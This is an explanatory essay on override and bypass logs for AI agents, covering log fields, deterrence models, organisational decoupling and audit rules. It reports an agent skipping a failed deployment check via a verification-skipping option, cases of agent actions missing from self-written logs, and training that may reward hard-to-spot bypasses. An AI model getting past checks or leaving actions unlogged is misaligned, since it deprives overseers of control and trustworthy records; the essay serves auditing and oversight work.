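# Override and bypass logs that nobody reads in AI agent deployments

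## What override and bypass logs record, and what it takes to read one

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by itself, running commands and using other software. A company might ask an agent to fix a bug on its website, and the agent would read the code, change it, run the tests and release the new version. A mistaken command can delete data or send a private file to a stranger, so teams that run agents add checks, which are steps meant to stop an action or have it reconsidered before it happens. A check may be a rule that blocks certain commands, a required review by a second person, or a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve a single action.

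Checks also hold up legitimate work, so teams leave people ways around them. An override is a person's decision to set a check aside in one case. A bypass is any action that goes ahead without its usual check, whether a person or an agent caused it. Logging such events is older than AI agents. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987), written for US government computers, lists any override of the sensitivity markings on printed pages among the events a secure system must be able to record. Does a log of overrides and bypasses make anyone safer when nobody reads it? If it mostly does not, what would it take to get the records read and acted on?

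### Where overrides and bypasses come from

A language model cannot run anything directly. It writes a request, called a tool call, that names a tool and the details, such as which command to run or which recipient to message. The program around the model carries out the request, and any checks happen before it does. In the automatic mode of the coding agent Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and searches pass freely, while shell commands and web requests go to a second model that decides whether the user authorised them. If a request is refused, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task.

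People set checks aside at several points. A developer tired of approving every command can start an agent such as Claude Code with all permission prompts off. That one override may let hundreds of later actions through, each of them a bypass. At Cloudflare, an engineer with an urgent fix can force a merge (the step that adds new code to the shared version) past an automated reviewer by commenting "break glass", according to the company's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). An administrator locked out by a failed login system can sign in through an emergency account, like the last-resort one in Commvault's *Break-glass account*. In an emergency, staff at Britain's Ministry of Justice can get into a code team or cloud account that was previously closed to them.

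Break-glass access, named after the pane over a fire alarm, is an override built in for emergencies. It lets the person in at once, on condition that the system records the use and somebody reviews it later. Hospitals use a version of it for patient charts that need extra protection. The American Medical Association, in *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*, describes a user who must authenticate again and write down a specific reason before the chart opens, while designated security or compliance staff monitor each access.

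An agent can get past a check without a person deciding that it should. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with an option that skips verification. A plain command log would record a failure and then a success, with nothing labeled "bypass", so a reader would have to know what the option does to notice the bypass.

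Often the log lacks even that much. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that looks up customer records and sends an email. The log shows both actions, but not that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, that the agent rewrote it, or that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor therefore cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy. The paper finds that current tools rarely represent retries and approvals as distinct phases of a task.

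Sometimes a bypass leaves no entry, because the agent or the program that runs it writes the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent's log passes every test for tampering. It has a valid signature, and each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one. The log holds three emails, but the company's mail gateway, which the agent does not control, shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. Signatures protect existing entries but cannot reveal one that was never written. The paper also cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log kept by an agent's own software. Chained fingerprints over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software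 flagged all 28. To detect bypasses, a team therefore needs at least one record that neither the agent nor the software running it writes.

### One entry, with and without its fields

In this invented example, an online shop requires a second engineer to review every change before its release agent deploys it. Late one evening, card payments start to fail, and the engineer on call overrides the requirement. The middle column shows a full log entry for the override, and the right-hand column shows the same event in a log that records less detail.

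| Field | Full entry | Thin entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 17 October 2026, 22:41 | 17 October 2026, 22:41 |
| Who | m.okafor, engineer on call | m.okafor |
| Which agent | release-agent, version 3.2 | release-agent |
| Which check | Second-person review before release (rule 14, version 6) | (missing) |
| Stated reason | "Card payments failing, incident 5120, no reviewer awake" | (missing) |
| Scope | Releases to the checkout service | (missing) |
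| Duration | 30 minutes, until 23:11 | (missing) |
| Result | 22:44, payment fix released; 22:58, refund limit raised from £50 to £500 | Release allowed |

Someone with the full entry can check it in about a minute. They can look up whether incident 5120 exists and see that the release at 22:44 fits the stated reason. The release at 22:58 raised the refund limit, which has nothing to do with failing cards, although it fell within the override's scope and half-hour window. So the override was justified, but an unrelated change also went through under it. The reader still has to find out who wanted the refund change and why an emergency override covers a whole service when it could cover one named release.

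A reader can learn none of this from the thin entry, which doesn't mention the refund limit. A fully reviewed release would leave the same line, so the reader cannot tell that anyone set a check aside. Even a reader who suspects it cannot judge whether the engineer had a good reason, whether the agent stayed within its permission, or whether that permission is still open.

Real logs can resemble the thin column. Anthropic's monitoring documentation for Claude Code lists the values that mark where each permission decision came from. One value, "config", covers project settings, personal rules, company policy, the active permission mode, an earlier grant in the same session and harmless tools. The event does not show which of these applied, so a routine file read and a command that ran because the prompts were off can carry the same label. The text of the command appears only if detailed logging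 is on. A change of permission mode gets its own event, with the old mode, the new mode and usually the trigger, but the documentation lists no field for the reason. In shared channels where the agent works under the organisation's identity, the user fields do not reliably identify who made the request.

Drafts of new standards fill only some of these gaps. The IETF (2026), the body that writes the internet's technical standards, sets out seven minimum fields in a draft on agent authorisation:

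- the agent's identity
- the person or system it acts for
- the resource
- the action and the decision on it
- the time, with an identifier that links related events
- the state of risk that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, with its cause

None of them holds the stated reason for an override or its duration. Zhao and colleagues, discussing the draft's successor, add that the minimum leaves out details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) requires more, including the purpose a person approved, the rule that matched and the approval status. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) says an auditor must be able to see overrides and policy versions, among other things.

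Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many other events the log contains. Suppose the shop allows engineers to skip the second review only during an open incident. Without the incident number, a reviewer can only mark the override "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues also warn that an approval missing from the record may still have happened.

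A reader also needs to know which system wrote the field. In another case that Zhao and colleagues constructed, an agent emails an attachment to a press address, and its own log records a confirmation under a user's account, but the server that issues permissions has no matching grant. The reader can conclude only that the agent's interface registered a confirmation. The IETF draft therefore forbids agents to treat such a confirmation as sufficient authorisation.

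When an agent bypasses a check on its own, nobody enters a reason. The nearest substitute is the model's written reasoning, which some teams keep in the action trail, the stored record of what an agent saw and did during a task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected. The design in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) deliberately omits reasoning because it varies between models, raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and model providers may forbid customers to log it. Without the reasoning, a reader can see that an agent skipped verification but has little idea whether it took the failed check for a glitch or for a barrier.

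### From a record to a change

Even the full entry makes nobody safer just by existing. For the shop to gain anything from it, six things have to happen:

1. The system records the override and both releases.
2. Something brings the entry to a person's attention, such as an alert, a weekly list or a puzzled question from the accounts department.
3. That person reads it.
4. The reader judges whether the stated reason covered both releases, and records the judgement.
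5. Somebody acts on the judgement by restoring the old refund limit and asking how the change got in.
6. The team changes the check or the permission, so that the next emergency override covers one named release.

In a review, a reader examines a log entry, decides whether the action was justified and records the decision. Triage is the earlier step of deciding which entries or alerts get a full review, and in what order. Review coverage is the share of logged overrides and bypasses that are reviewed.

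Many entries rightly stop at the fourth step, because the override was fine and nothing needs to change. The rest have to get through all six steps, and some are lost at each one. If each step succeeded 80% of the time (an invented figure), about 26% of the overrides that should lead to a change would do so (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Perfect recording would raise that only to 33% if the other five steps stayed the same.

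Security specialists recognized early on that recording events and reading the record are separate jobs. The National Computer Security Center explained that, for most classes of government system, an administrator usually had only to review the audit trail at some time after the event. Systems in the more demanding classes had to monitor events themselves and notify the administrator immediately once suspicious ones passed a threshold. Ten years later, *Audit Trails* (1997), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, says that even the best-planned trail is "of limited value without timely review of the logged data".

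### What an unread log can still do

Even a log of limited value has some, and how much depends on whether people use it to deter misuse, detect a problem in time, or reconstruct events afterwards.

Detection is the most demanding use of a log, because a person or an automated reader has to notice the entry, read it, judge it and act before the harm is complete. If customers can claim £500 refunds from 22:58 on Saturday and nobody reads the log until Monday, the shop can lose money all weekend even though the log recorded what it should.

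Deterrence depends on what people expect, so it is harder to tie to particular steps. NIST held that users are less likely to try to get around security policy if they know that a log will record their actions. On that view, recording is enough if people know about it. The National Computer Security Center had earlier set a stricter condition, that a would-be offender must know both that the log exists and that someone actively uses it to catch attempts. If the Center was right, an unread log deters people only while they believe that somebody reads it.

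A log kept for reconstructing events can be useful even if nobody reads it for years. NIST compared such a log to an insurance policy, which the owner maintains but doesn't use until something like a system outage. The National Computer Security Center likewise pointed out that an audit trail helps to assess the damage even after a bypass has succeeded. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. Linked records from all the parties would show whose agent went wrong and so who might owe a refund, but the traveller had no reason to read them before the ticket arrived.

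An unread log can help a later investigation only if it is complete, safe from alteration and still there. In another case from Zhao and colleagues, the agent's entry for an email lacks two fields, and the server log for that hour, which might have supplied them, was lost in a storage migration, so nobody can establish whether a person approved the message. Someone who read the logs regularly might have noticed the missing fields and the missing hour in time to fix the logging. If nobody reads the logs, such gaps will probably go unnoticed until someone investigates an incident.

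## Theory: when a log changes behaviour, and why organisations keep logs unread

The National Computer Security Center said that a log deters only people who know somebody uses it. People still disagree about this, and some engineers doubt that logging is worth the effort at all.

### Three positions on logging

The argument for keeping a log that people seldom read starts with the harm done by refusing access. In *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives*, Zhao and Johnson (2010) consider large firms where thousands of employees use thousands of applications. Managers who grant too little access keep employees from doing valuable work, and managers who grant too much risk misuse. Zhao and Johnson propose letting employees raise their own access when they judge it necessary, while the firm audits these cases and attaches incentives to them. In their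 game-theoretic model, where each side chooses with the other's choices in mind, the scheme limits both errors and keeps the firm flexible.

*Justifying Breaking the Glass* (Eargle et al., 2012) looks at break-glass access, which some staff in hospitals and banks may abuse, and calls accountability a promising way to change how people with broad access behave. On this view, a log is useful because staff expect they may have to answer for an entry, and reading only a few entries can maintain that expectation.

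Critics reply that a log nobody reviews only makes a deployment look safe. The Center's condition is an early form of this objection. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) offer a harsher form in *Institutionalized Organizations*, arguing that many organisations adopt procedures because outsiders regard them as proper, and then avoid inspecting what happens under them. An override log would protect such an organisation's reputation for control, whatever its agents were doing.

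Other teams prefer to block dangerous actions rather than log them, and Claude Code's automatic mode can do this. At the online shop where an engineer overrode a review to fix card payments, a rule against changing refund limits through an emergency override would have stopped the 22:58 change. Blocking has the clearest advantage when harm is quick and permanent, as with deleted data or an email sent to a stranger.

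But a team can block only what it can describe in advance, and a rule that is too broad leads people back to overrides. So blocking and logging suit different actions. The harder dispute is over whether a rarely read log deters people or is only for show, and some arithmetic helps here.

### The deterrence condition

Deterrence theory comes from criminology and treats a would-be offender as a person who weighs benefits against costs. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, apply it to internal audits, building on the economist Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime and punishment. One of their examples is a hospital employee tempted to look at a patient's record without a good reason. If the hospital audits that record with probability p, the employee's expected payoff is

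p × (Uₐ − x) + (1 − p) × Uᵤ

Here Uₐ is what the employee gains if an audit follows, Uᵤ is the gain if none does, and x is the punishment. If both gains equal b, the expression simplifies to b − p × x, so the employee benefits from looking only when b is larger than p × x.

In the model, auditing a violation always exposes it. Real readers miss things, so a team needs one more factor, q, the chance that a reader who opens the entry recognises the misuse. Misuse is then discouraged when

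b < p × q × S

where b is the benefit to the person, p the chance that somebody reads the entry, and S the cost to the person if the reader recognises the misuse.

Suppose an engineer at the shop could save 10 minutes by skipping a review for no good reason. If a reader caught it, the engineer would lose a working day, or 480 minutes, to interviews and retraining. A reader who opens the entry recognises the misuse half the time. If p is the chance that an entry is read, the log deters the engineer when 10 < p × 0.5 × 480. So p must exceed 10/240, or about 4.2%, which means reading slightly more than one entry in 24.

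That threshold is surprisingly low, which supports the view that a rarely read log can work. But the result depends heavily on the other numbers, as these invented variations show.

| Situation | b (minutes) | q | S (minutes) | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 0.5 | 480 | 4.2% |
| Thin log entries, so readers rarely recognise misuse | 10 | 0.1 | 480 | 21% |
| The only cost is an hour with a manager | 10 | 0.5 | 60 | 33% |
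| Skipping the review saves two hours | 120 | 0.5 | 480 | 50% |
| Skipping the review saves five hours | 300 | 0.5 | 480 | 125%, so no amount of reading deters |

In the last row, the team could read every entry and still deter nobody. It would have to improve the entries, increase the penalty for getting caught, or block the action.

Doubling the punishment S has the same effect in the formula as doubling the reading rate, so a manager might want to raise S and read less. Blocki and colleagues give one reason for restraint. In their model, a harsh punishment policy hurts the hospital whether or not it catches anyone, because fear at work lowers productivity. A second reason is that readers of override logs sometimes mistake an honest emergency for misuse. An engineer who fears losing a day over such a mistake may leave the card payments broken until morning.

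Research on people also suggests that the certainty and severity of a sanction are not interchangeable. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* (Kuo, Talley and Cheng, 2019) cites a meta-analysis by Pratt and colleagues in which certainty mattered more than severity, especially for white-collar offences such as fraud and regulatory breaches. In the paper's own survey of 303 employees at a large Taiwanese medical centre, staff who thought punishment more certain, or more severe, reported stronger intentions to follow the privacy policy for patient records.

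This is weak evidence about behaviour because the researchers gave questionnaires to units that were willing to take part, and asked people what they intended to do. Kuo and colleagues note that earlier studies of deterrence in information security had mixed results, and that some found monitoring worsened employees' attitudes. A hospital trial of warnings is a better test because the warnings followed actual misuse.

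The survey does capture that deterrence depends on what people believe. Staff reported whether they expected a penalty, and the p in the formula is likewise the probability as the engineer perceives it. If everyone at the shop believes that a security team reads a tenth of the overrides, the log deters 10-minute misuse even if that team no longer exists.

The belief that someone reads the log weakens as overrides go unquestioned. Suppose the security team read one override in 24 and asked the engineer a question each time. The chance of 70 overrides in a row without a question would be about 5%. Ten engineers who share their experiences could reach 70 overrides in a few weeks and reasonably conclude that nobody is reading the log. A newcomer may take longer to find out, and a colleague who used to work in security may know from the start. An unread log therefore deters people only for a while,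 and has the least effect on those who know the organisation best.

The same reasoning applies to a log that somebody reads. If the reader approves entries silently, staff can't tell whether anyone has read them. A short note saying "read, no concerns" takes little effort and keeps staff's estimate of p close to its true value.

### Random reading, and the temptation to stop

A team that can read only some log entries has to choose which ones. Game theorists have studied this choice since they worked on arms control in the 1960s. They model it as an inspection game, in which an inspector checks whether another party keeps to the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys this work, including its applications to accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes the inspector's main aim as deterring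 violations. If one happens anyway, the inspector wants to detect it as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability.

The inspector usually can't check everything. von Stengel (2014) generalises a classic game by Dresher, in which an inspector must spread a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods. The inspector's best strategy in von Stengel's version is random. In the shop, for example, engineers might make 100 overrides a month when a reader has time for five. If the reader always takes the first five of the month, engineers soon learn that p is 100% for those and zero for the other 95, and anyone who wants to skip a review for convenience waits a few days. If the reader picks five at random, each override has a 5% chance of being read, which is above the 4.2% threshold, so the same amount of work discourages 10-minute misuse all month.

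A fixed monthly quota stops deterring engineers once they know it has been used up. In the abstract of a talk on the game, von Stengel says that an inspector who commits to the strategy can induce legal behaviour as long as inspections remain. If the shop's engineers hear by the twelfth that the reader has already read the month's five entries, they know that any override for the rest of the month will go unread. The reader can avoid this by giving every override its own 5% chance of being read, but the workload would then be uneven, with two entries in some months and nine in others.

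Commitment also matters because reading takes more time than it saves when misuse is rare, which helps to explain why logs go unread even in well-meaning teams. Suppose that reading an entry takes 5 minutes, that an undetected misuse takes the shop 100 minutes to repair, and that a reader who recognises it in time saves all 100. Since the reader recognises half of all misuse, reading saves an average of 50 minutes per misused override. Reading therefore saves more time than it takes only if more than one override in ten is misuse. A reader who decides each month whether to continue will notice that nearly all entries are fine and stop. Engineers then learn that nobody reads the log, and misuse rises until reading looks worthwhile again.

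With these figures, the game without commitment reaches equilibrium when 10% of overrides are misuse and the reader opens about 4.2% of all overrides. The shop loses an average of 10 minutes per override. If the shop instead commits to reading 5% of overrides whatever it finds, 10-minute misuse is no longer worthwhile, and the average loss falls to the 15 seconds per override spent reading. The reader will then almost never catch anything, so a manager who judges the reading by its catches would cancel it, removing the deterrent that kept misuse rare.

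Blocki and colleagues model auditing as a Stackelberg game, in which the organisation commits to an audit policy and announces it before the employee responds. Committing first leaves the organisation better off than it would be in any equilibrium where both sides choose at the same time. The policy should still work when employees know the odds, so the shop can publish its 5% review rate as long as it keeps secret which entries will be reviewed.

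The model then allows some targets to be more tempting than others. The organisation has one audit to allocate, and it chooses each target's probability of being audited and the level of punishment. Blocki and colleagues prove that, leaving aside extreme cases, the organisation does best by either never auditing a target or auditing it just often enough to make it no more attractive than the one the employee chooses. Auditing a target more often than that would waste effort that could go to another.

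The more time an override saves, the more tempting it is to misuse, so reviewers should read a larger share of the overrides that save the most time. Suppose 70 of the shop's 100 monthly overrides save the engineer 2 minutes each, 25 save 10 minutes and five save an hour. With q and S as before, the required reading rates are 0.8%, 4.2% and 25%. Discouraging misuse in all three groups then takes about three readings a month on average, whereas applying the 25% rate to every override would take 25.

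Later work relaxes some of the simplifications. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) deals with auditors who can each examine only some kinds of violation. This is usual in a company, where a database engineer can judge a deleted table but perhaps not a changed refund limit. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) lets the auditor set a separate audit probability for each report that an agent might make. "Agents" here means strategic parties, as in economics. The reason someone gives in an override log is such a report. If the shop never reads overrides marked "incident", people with worse reasons will start to write "incident".

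All of these models assume that somebody acts on what the reader finds and that the opponent calculates. But many needless overrides come from habit or hurry, and a person who hasn't thought about the log won't respond to a change in p.

### When an AI agent causes the bypass

The condition requires a decision-maker who cares about S and believes p. An AI agent has no working day to lose, and it's unclear whether it can care about any S or believe any p. A team can write in an agent's instructions that people review its action trail, and the agent may then act more carefully, but this is a different mechanism from a sanction. An agent that starts each task without memory of earlier ones also can't learn from experience that nobody reads the log, so whatever it "believes" about p comes from its training and instructions. A team would have to test on its own agent whether telling it about the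 review reduces bypasses, and for how long.

A log is more likely to change behaviour by influencing the person who granted the bypass. A developer who turns off all permission prompts has time and a reputation to lose. Suppose the agent then takes 300 actions without a prompt and a reader samples 1% of actions at random. The reader has about a 95% chance of opening at least one of them, and so will probably find out if the developer was not entitled to turn the prompts off. If the developer was entitled to do so but one of the 300 actions was harmful, the reader has only a 1% chance of opening that action. A sampling rate high enough to deter the developer will therefore rarely catch a single harmful action by the agent.

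This route also needs a rule that whoever grants a bypass is accountable for what happens under it. Without that rule, S is close to zero for everybody. When the agent finds its own way past a check, as it did when it reran the deployment with verification skipped, nobody has granted the bypass. The nearest responsible person is whoever gave the agent a tool that had that option.

A team can also withdraw permissions. If a reader sees that the release agent changed refund limits during an emergency, the team can remove its access to refund settings. This works even if the agent isn't deterred, because it can no longer make the change. But somebody must first read the entry and judge it. Developers can also use recorded bypasses in later training as examples of what a model should avoid, but only those that a reader or a grading program has recognised. If bypasses that the grader misses earn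 the same reward as honest work, training may favour bypasses that are harder to spot. Many companies that deploy agents rent the model from a provider and cannot retrain it themselves.

So the argument for a rarely read log is weaker for agents than for people, who can change their behaviour just because they expect someone to review the log. Most of the benefit of logging agents comes after a reader finds something, and an unread log does little except possibly influence the humans who grant permissions.

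### Why organisations keep logs they do not read

Reading 5% of entries may be enough to discourage small misuse, yet some organisations store every entry and read none. Some lack the staff or get too many false alarms. Others stop reading because the log seems to show no problems. Organisational sociologists add that, even when staff are available, a log may go unread because it already serves the purpose the organisation adopted it for.

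Meyer and Rowan observe that organisations often ignore their own formal rules. Formal structure was usually explained as a way to coordinate work efficiently. They propose that it also comes from shared ideas about what a proper organisation has, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. These ideas are found in public opinion, the professions, laws and courts. Meyer and Rowan call them myths because people take them for granted without evidence that they work in the case at hand. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy and resources, and is more likely to survive, whether or not they improve its work. Using an accepted technique also shows that the organisation is acting responsibly and helps it defend against claims of negligence.

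Such structures fit the daily work badly because general rules don't suit every particular case, and rules from different sources may conflict. Meyer and Rowan consider four responses and find problems with each. An organisation that rejects the rules loses support. One that follows them rigidly has to cut itself off from outsiders, who would otherwise soon see that the rules don't work. Cynically admitting that the structure doesn't fit the work undermines the structure, and promising reform concedes that the present one is no good.

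Organisations instead decouple, allowing a lasting gap between their formal structure and their work. Managers delegate to professionals and assume that everybody acts in good faith. Inspection threatens this arrangement because, in such an organisation, a close match between rules and work "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". Meyer and Rowan therefore expect these organisations to inspect little and to make any remaining inspection ceremonial.

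The theory describes schools, hospitals and companies of the 1970s, so applying it to override logs is an inference, though a natural one. The shop tells its customers that a second engineer reviews every change. A log that nobody reads supports that promise, because its existence suggests control. If the manager had someone read it carefully, that person might report that engineers skip the review twice a week and that a third of the reasons they give make no sense. The manager would then have to fix the process or stop making the promise. It is easier to leave the log unread, which lets the shop keep making the promise without anyone having to lie.

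Meyer and Rowan expected closer control in organisations whose product outsiders can easily judge. An agent's speed and finished work are fairly easy to judge, but the number of accidents that a review prevented is not. A team can therefore manage its agents' output tightly while handling their overrides ceremonially.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, reconsider decoupling in light of growing demands for accountability and transparency. The familiar kind is a gap between policy and practice, where an organisation does not do what its policy says, as with the Australian clinics that did not follow their written policies. Bromley and Powell add a gap between means and ends, where the organisation carries out the policy but the policy does little to achieve its purpose.

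Both can happen to the same log. If the shop's policy requires a review of every override within a week and nobody does it, the shop's practice doesn't match its policy. Suppose an auditor complains and the shop appoints a reader, who marks every entry "reviewed" after confirming that the reason field isn't empty. The shop now follows its policy, but the reader would still approve the raised refund limit.

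The deterrence condition can fail even when someone reads every entry. A reader who opens 100% of entries but recognises only 1% of misuse imposes an expected penalty of 4.8 minutes (1 × 0.01 × 480), too little to discourage a shortcut that saves 10 minutes. A reader who opens 5% of entries and recognises half of the misuse in them imposes 12 minutes (0.05 × 0.5 × 480), which is enough. A dashboard of review coverage would still rank the first reader higher.

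An unread log can also fully satisfy a modest policy. If the shop promises only to log all overrides, it complies by storing them. There is then no gap between policy and practice, even though storing the overrides does not by itself make the deployment safer.

Michael Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, asks why such records keep multiplying despite so much criticism. "Audit society" is his term for a society in which organisations increasingly arrange themselves so that others can audit them. He describes the audit trail as a two-stage process. Staff first turn events into simplified, standard traces, such as a ticked box or a log line, and the organisation then combines these into reports and rankings. People who repeatedly produce these records come to treat them as the facts of performance, even when they know how much the records leave out, and so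 they extend the method to new areas.

An override log fits the pattern. Each entry reduces a late-night decision to a few fields. Someone can then write in a quarterly report that the shop had 212 overrides and logged every one, without opening an entry. After an incident, the easy improvement is to add another field or store entries for longer, because either one visibly strengthens the audit trail, while giving someone more time to read the log wouldn't show up in it.

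Power doesn't regard the audit trail as harmful in itself. Recording can make a value visible in an organisation when it otherwise wouldn't be. For example, a manager can ask why one team has ten times as many overrides as another only if the log distinguishes overrides from ordinary releases. The model is theoretical and does not measure how often records help or harm, but it gives a reason not to dismiss a log just because the organisation adopted it for appearances.

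People can more easily interpret a rule to suit themselves when it is vague. Edelman's *Working law* examines why discrimination persists in American workplaces although virtually all companies have policies against it. Part of the answer is that civil rights law is broad and ambiguous, which leaves managers to shape what it means in daily practice. Compliance is symbolic when a firm can point to a policy or an office as proof that it obeys the law but changes little in how it treats people. A rule that required "appropriate oversight" of AI agents would leave similar room for interpretation. The people who decide what counts as oversight would often be the people whose overrides need reviewing, and storing a log would be their easiest option.

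A log can easily go unread without anyone planning it. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where responses arose locally, without coordination across the firm, the gap between policy and practice could be deliberate or could simply emerge. With an unread log, for example, the platform team may switch on logging and assume that security reads it, while security assumes that each product team reads its own. Assigning a reader might help in that case, but exposing deception would not, because nobody set out to deceive.

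Policymakers may understand the situation better than decoupling theorists suppose. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, point out that decoupling researchers usually take policymakers at their word. If some policymakers ask for logs mainly to be seen to act, an unread log still serves their purpose.

### When a policy adopted for show becomes practice

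However, a ceremonial review can become a real one. Once a company says that it reviews overrides, employees can hold it to that, and somebody hired to look after the log may start to read it. Meyer and Rowan themselves noticed that people who support an organisation's public image also commit themselves to making things work out of public view.

The best evidence in Power's account comes from Espeland and Sauder's research on school rankings. Schools disliked the rankings and thought them crude, yet they paid increasing attention to the underlying figures, such as how many students found jobs, and changed what they did. This contradicts decoupling theory, which would predict that schools appear to respond to the rankings but carry on as before. Power concludes that even efforts to resist rankings extended their influence.

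That case is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, rankings are public and comparative, so outsiders reacted to every figure. An override log normally has no such audience, and the same pressure probably wouldn't build up without one, such as a customer who asks each quarter what the reviews found. Second, schools adapted to what the rankings measured, which critics thought was damaging their real purpose. A team under pressure over its number of overrides could make fewer unjustified ones, but it could equally give its agents wider standing permissions, so that the same actions are no longer logged as overrides.

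## Laws, standards and public documentation: keeping records compared with reviewing them

Few outsiders read an override log, but a regulator may, and so may an assessor, who checks whether an organisation meets a standard, often for a fee. Whether assessors want to see reviews of the log or only the records depends on the rule they apply. Rules and guidance are evidence of what organisations have to do, and published descriptions of agents are evidence of what their makers say the agents do. Neither shows what happens in practice, for example when card payments fail on a Saturday night.

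### Four sets of rules

The European Union's AI Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health information law, covers electronic patient records. PCI DSS is a security standard that card companies impose by contract on businesses that handle card data. NIST's SP 800-53 lists security measures, called controls, for US federal systems. One of them, AU-6, covers reviewing audit records.

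| | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | HIPAA Security Rule | PCI DSS, requirement 10 | NIST SP 800-53, AU-6 and related controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the log hold? | Events that help people identify risks and monitor the system | Activity in systems with electronic patient data; no list of fields | Security events and activity in systems that handle card data | Events the organisation selects |
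| How long must it last? | At least six months | No set period for logs; six years for required documentation | 12 months, with the latest 90 days at hand | A period the organisation sets |
| Who must read it? | Nobody named | Nobody named, but the organisation needs a review procedure | Automated tools; the business must address what they find | Nobody named; findings go to roles the organisation chooses |
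| How often? | No interval | "Regularly" | Daily for the most important systems | An interval the organisation sets |
| What proof does an assessor accept? | No specific test of reading | Policies and procedures, and evidence of their use | Policies, observation, interviews, the review tool | A selection from policies, interviews, findings and records of action taken |

All four require records. HIPAA, PCI DSS and the NIST control also require a person or a system to review those records, but only PCI DSS specifies how often.

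### The AI Act

No organisation has to follow the three AI Act articles yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The online shop's release agent would probably never fall under these articles, because releasing a shop's software is not a listed high-risk use.

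According to *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, monitor how it works. The article doesn't mention overrides or bypasses of checks, though many would be relevant to risk. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. Article 19 requires providers to keep any logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers.

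None of the three articles directly requires anyone to read the log. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. A deployer must therefore read the log weekly if the instructions require it, but could perhaps comply without opening an entry if they prescribe a dashboard of error rates instead.

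A deployer may prefer not to read its logs. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay, and it will find fewer such reasons if nobody opens the log. An authority might later decide that the deployer should have known, but by then the harm will have happened. The July amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order the operators it supervises to give access to their systems and retain documents, so an investigator could be the first person to read a log carefully.

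The Act sets a stricter rule for police who use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a particular suspect. They must request authorisation from a judge or another authority whose decisions are binding, beforehand or within 48 hours, except when they are first identifying a possible suspect from objective facts. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search at once and delete the personal data linked to it. This resembles break-glass access with a named kind of reviewer, a deadline and a consequence, all of which a company could write into its override policy.

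### Rules that require a review

US health law separates recording from reading more clearly. MUHC's *Information System Activity Review Overview*, written for a Missouri health system, explains that one HIPAA provision requires software that can log activity, while another covers the process of reviewing the logs. Even the logging provision requires more than storage, since HHS (2017), the US health department, describes it as a duty to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity". The review provision, quoted in the University of Rhode Island's *URI HIPAA SECURITY POLICY*, requires organisations to have procedures to "regularly review records of information system activity".

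Each organisation decides what "regularly" means, as the trade publication HIPAA Journal notes. Under the Rhode Island policy, for example, procedures must define which staff review the records, which activity is significant and how staff will report it. The university's health units keep documentation of the reviews for six years. Where possible, staff don't review activity on their own accounts. At the shop, this rule would stop the engineer who overrode the second-person review from also approving the log entry about it.

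Regulators have enforced the HIPAA duty to review systems, though late. AAPC, an association for medical coders, describes a 2013 case in which Idaho State University left patient data unsecured for ten months because firewalls on its servers were off. The HHS office that enforces HIPAA found that the university had no procedures for routine system reviews, which would have revealed the problem much sooner. The university eventually noticed the disabled firewalls itself and reported them, so the legal duty had not led to a review in time.

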